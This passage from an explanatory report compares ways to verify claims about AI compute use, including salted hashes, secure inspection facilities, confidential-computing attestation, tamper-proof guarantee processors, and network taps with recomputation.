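A hash hides a value poorly when there are few possibilities to try. If the claim contained a hash of the number of training steps, a reader could hash every number up to a million and find the match within seconds. The operator should append a long random value to the number before hashing and disclose that random value only to the auditor.

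Someone still has to check the summary against the full evidence. Baker and colleagues describe a secure facility in which the inspector supplies and runs the computers while the operator controls the surrounding room and everything that leaves it. If only "pass" or "fail" can leave, the inspector learns almost nothing else, but also has little information for investigating an odd result. Human auditors could investigate further if they saw intermediate results, but this would reduce secrecy somewhat. AI auditors might do the same and have their memories wiped afterwards, though Baker and colleagues say it is unclear when such systems will be reliable enough.

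The property attestation that Chantasantitam and colleagues built also keeps data and models private, but the verifier must trust Intel and NVIDIA. Zero-knowledge proofs, which mathematically prove a statement without revealing the data behind it, could remove the need for that trust. IFP's *Faster AI diffusion through hardware based verification* calls such methods "egregiously expensive" for AI. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* treats them as a fallback in case they mature, and prefers checks in a facility with no outside connections.

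### Three ways to build a verification system

Researchers disagree about which technology inspectors should rely on most. One option is to build on the confidential computing described so far. The best argument for it is that the chips are already in data centers and can report on code and data directly, whereas inspectors using outside sensors have to infer what a chip is doing. Baker and colleagues expect built-in features to eventually leave the smallest margin of error. The UK AI Security Institute has already used some of these features in a pilot to run confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined.

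The main objection to attestation is that the evidence comes from the operator's own chips. This is serious for an inspector who distrusts the operator, because the operator has the chips and as much time as it needs to attack them. Chipmakers also have commercial reasons to put speed before security, and they cannot repair a design flaw in silicon after sale. Baker and colleagues cite 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's confidential computing and related security technologies, and estimate that replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion.

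Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose purpose-built security hardware that would seal each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, simpler processor through which all data and instructions pass. This guarantee processor could count operations, sign the result and combine it with results from other devices. If someone tried to open the enclosure, it would erase the signing key and could disable the chip. The design would be open source, and rival states could examine it and take random samples of the hardware apart.

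This design deals with both physical attacks and the dependence on one country's chip makers. But nobody has built it to the required standard, and Petrie and colleagues expect that developing strong physical security and the verification software could take several years. Each state would also have to believe that the factory followed the published design. The processor could enforce rules as well as check them, so whoever controls its updates might be able to shut down another country's AI chips. To prevent this, Petrie and colleagues would require several states to approve any change to the rules, or leave enforcement out.

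Supporters of network taps and recomputation would leave the AI chips as they are. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) suggests logging what chips do and repeating a fraction of the work on hardware that both sides trust. Cankaya and colleagues go further, removing the need for any processor that both sides trust. Removing that need is the strongest reason for a rival state to prefer taps, which also work with chips that have no security features.

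However, taps at the edge miss work whose results never leave, and taps between the GPUs are much harder to build. Baker and colleagues write that capturing all communication between AI chips would mean redesigning the hardware around them. The data would also have to be unencrypted, or the operator would have to share the keys. That conflicts with confidential computing, since a tap on Blackwell's encrypted NVLink would record data that the operator may be unable to decrypt. Recomputation also has to reproduce the original result closely enough to expose a lie. Cankaya and colleagues report that exact repetition is already possible with the same hardware, software and batch size, but the operator has to log these details.

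The three approaches can be combined. Petrie and colleagues would start with existing confidential computing, add a custom network card to act as the guarantee processor, and rely on locks, seals and cameras until better enclosures exist. On the example cluster, the measured VM image could record the settings and session keys that recomputation needs. The inspector could then compare the chips' signed reports with the hashes from the edge of the cluster, and an operator who forged the reports would still have to produce data that matched the hashes.
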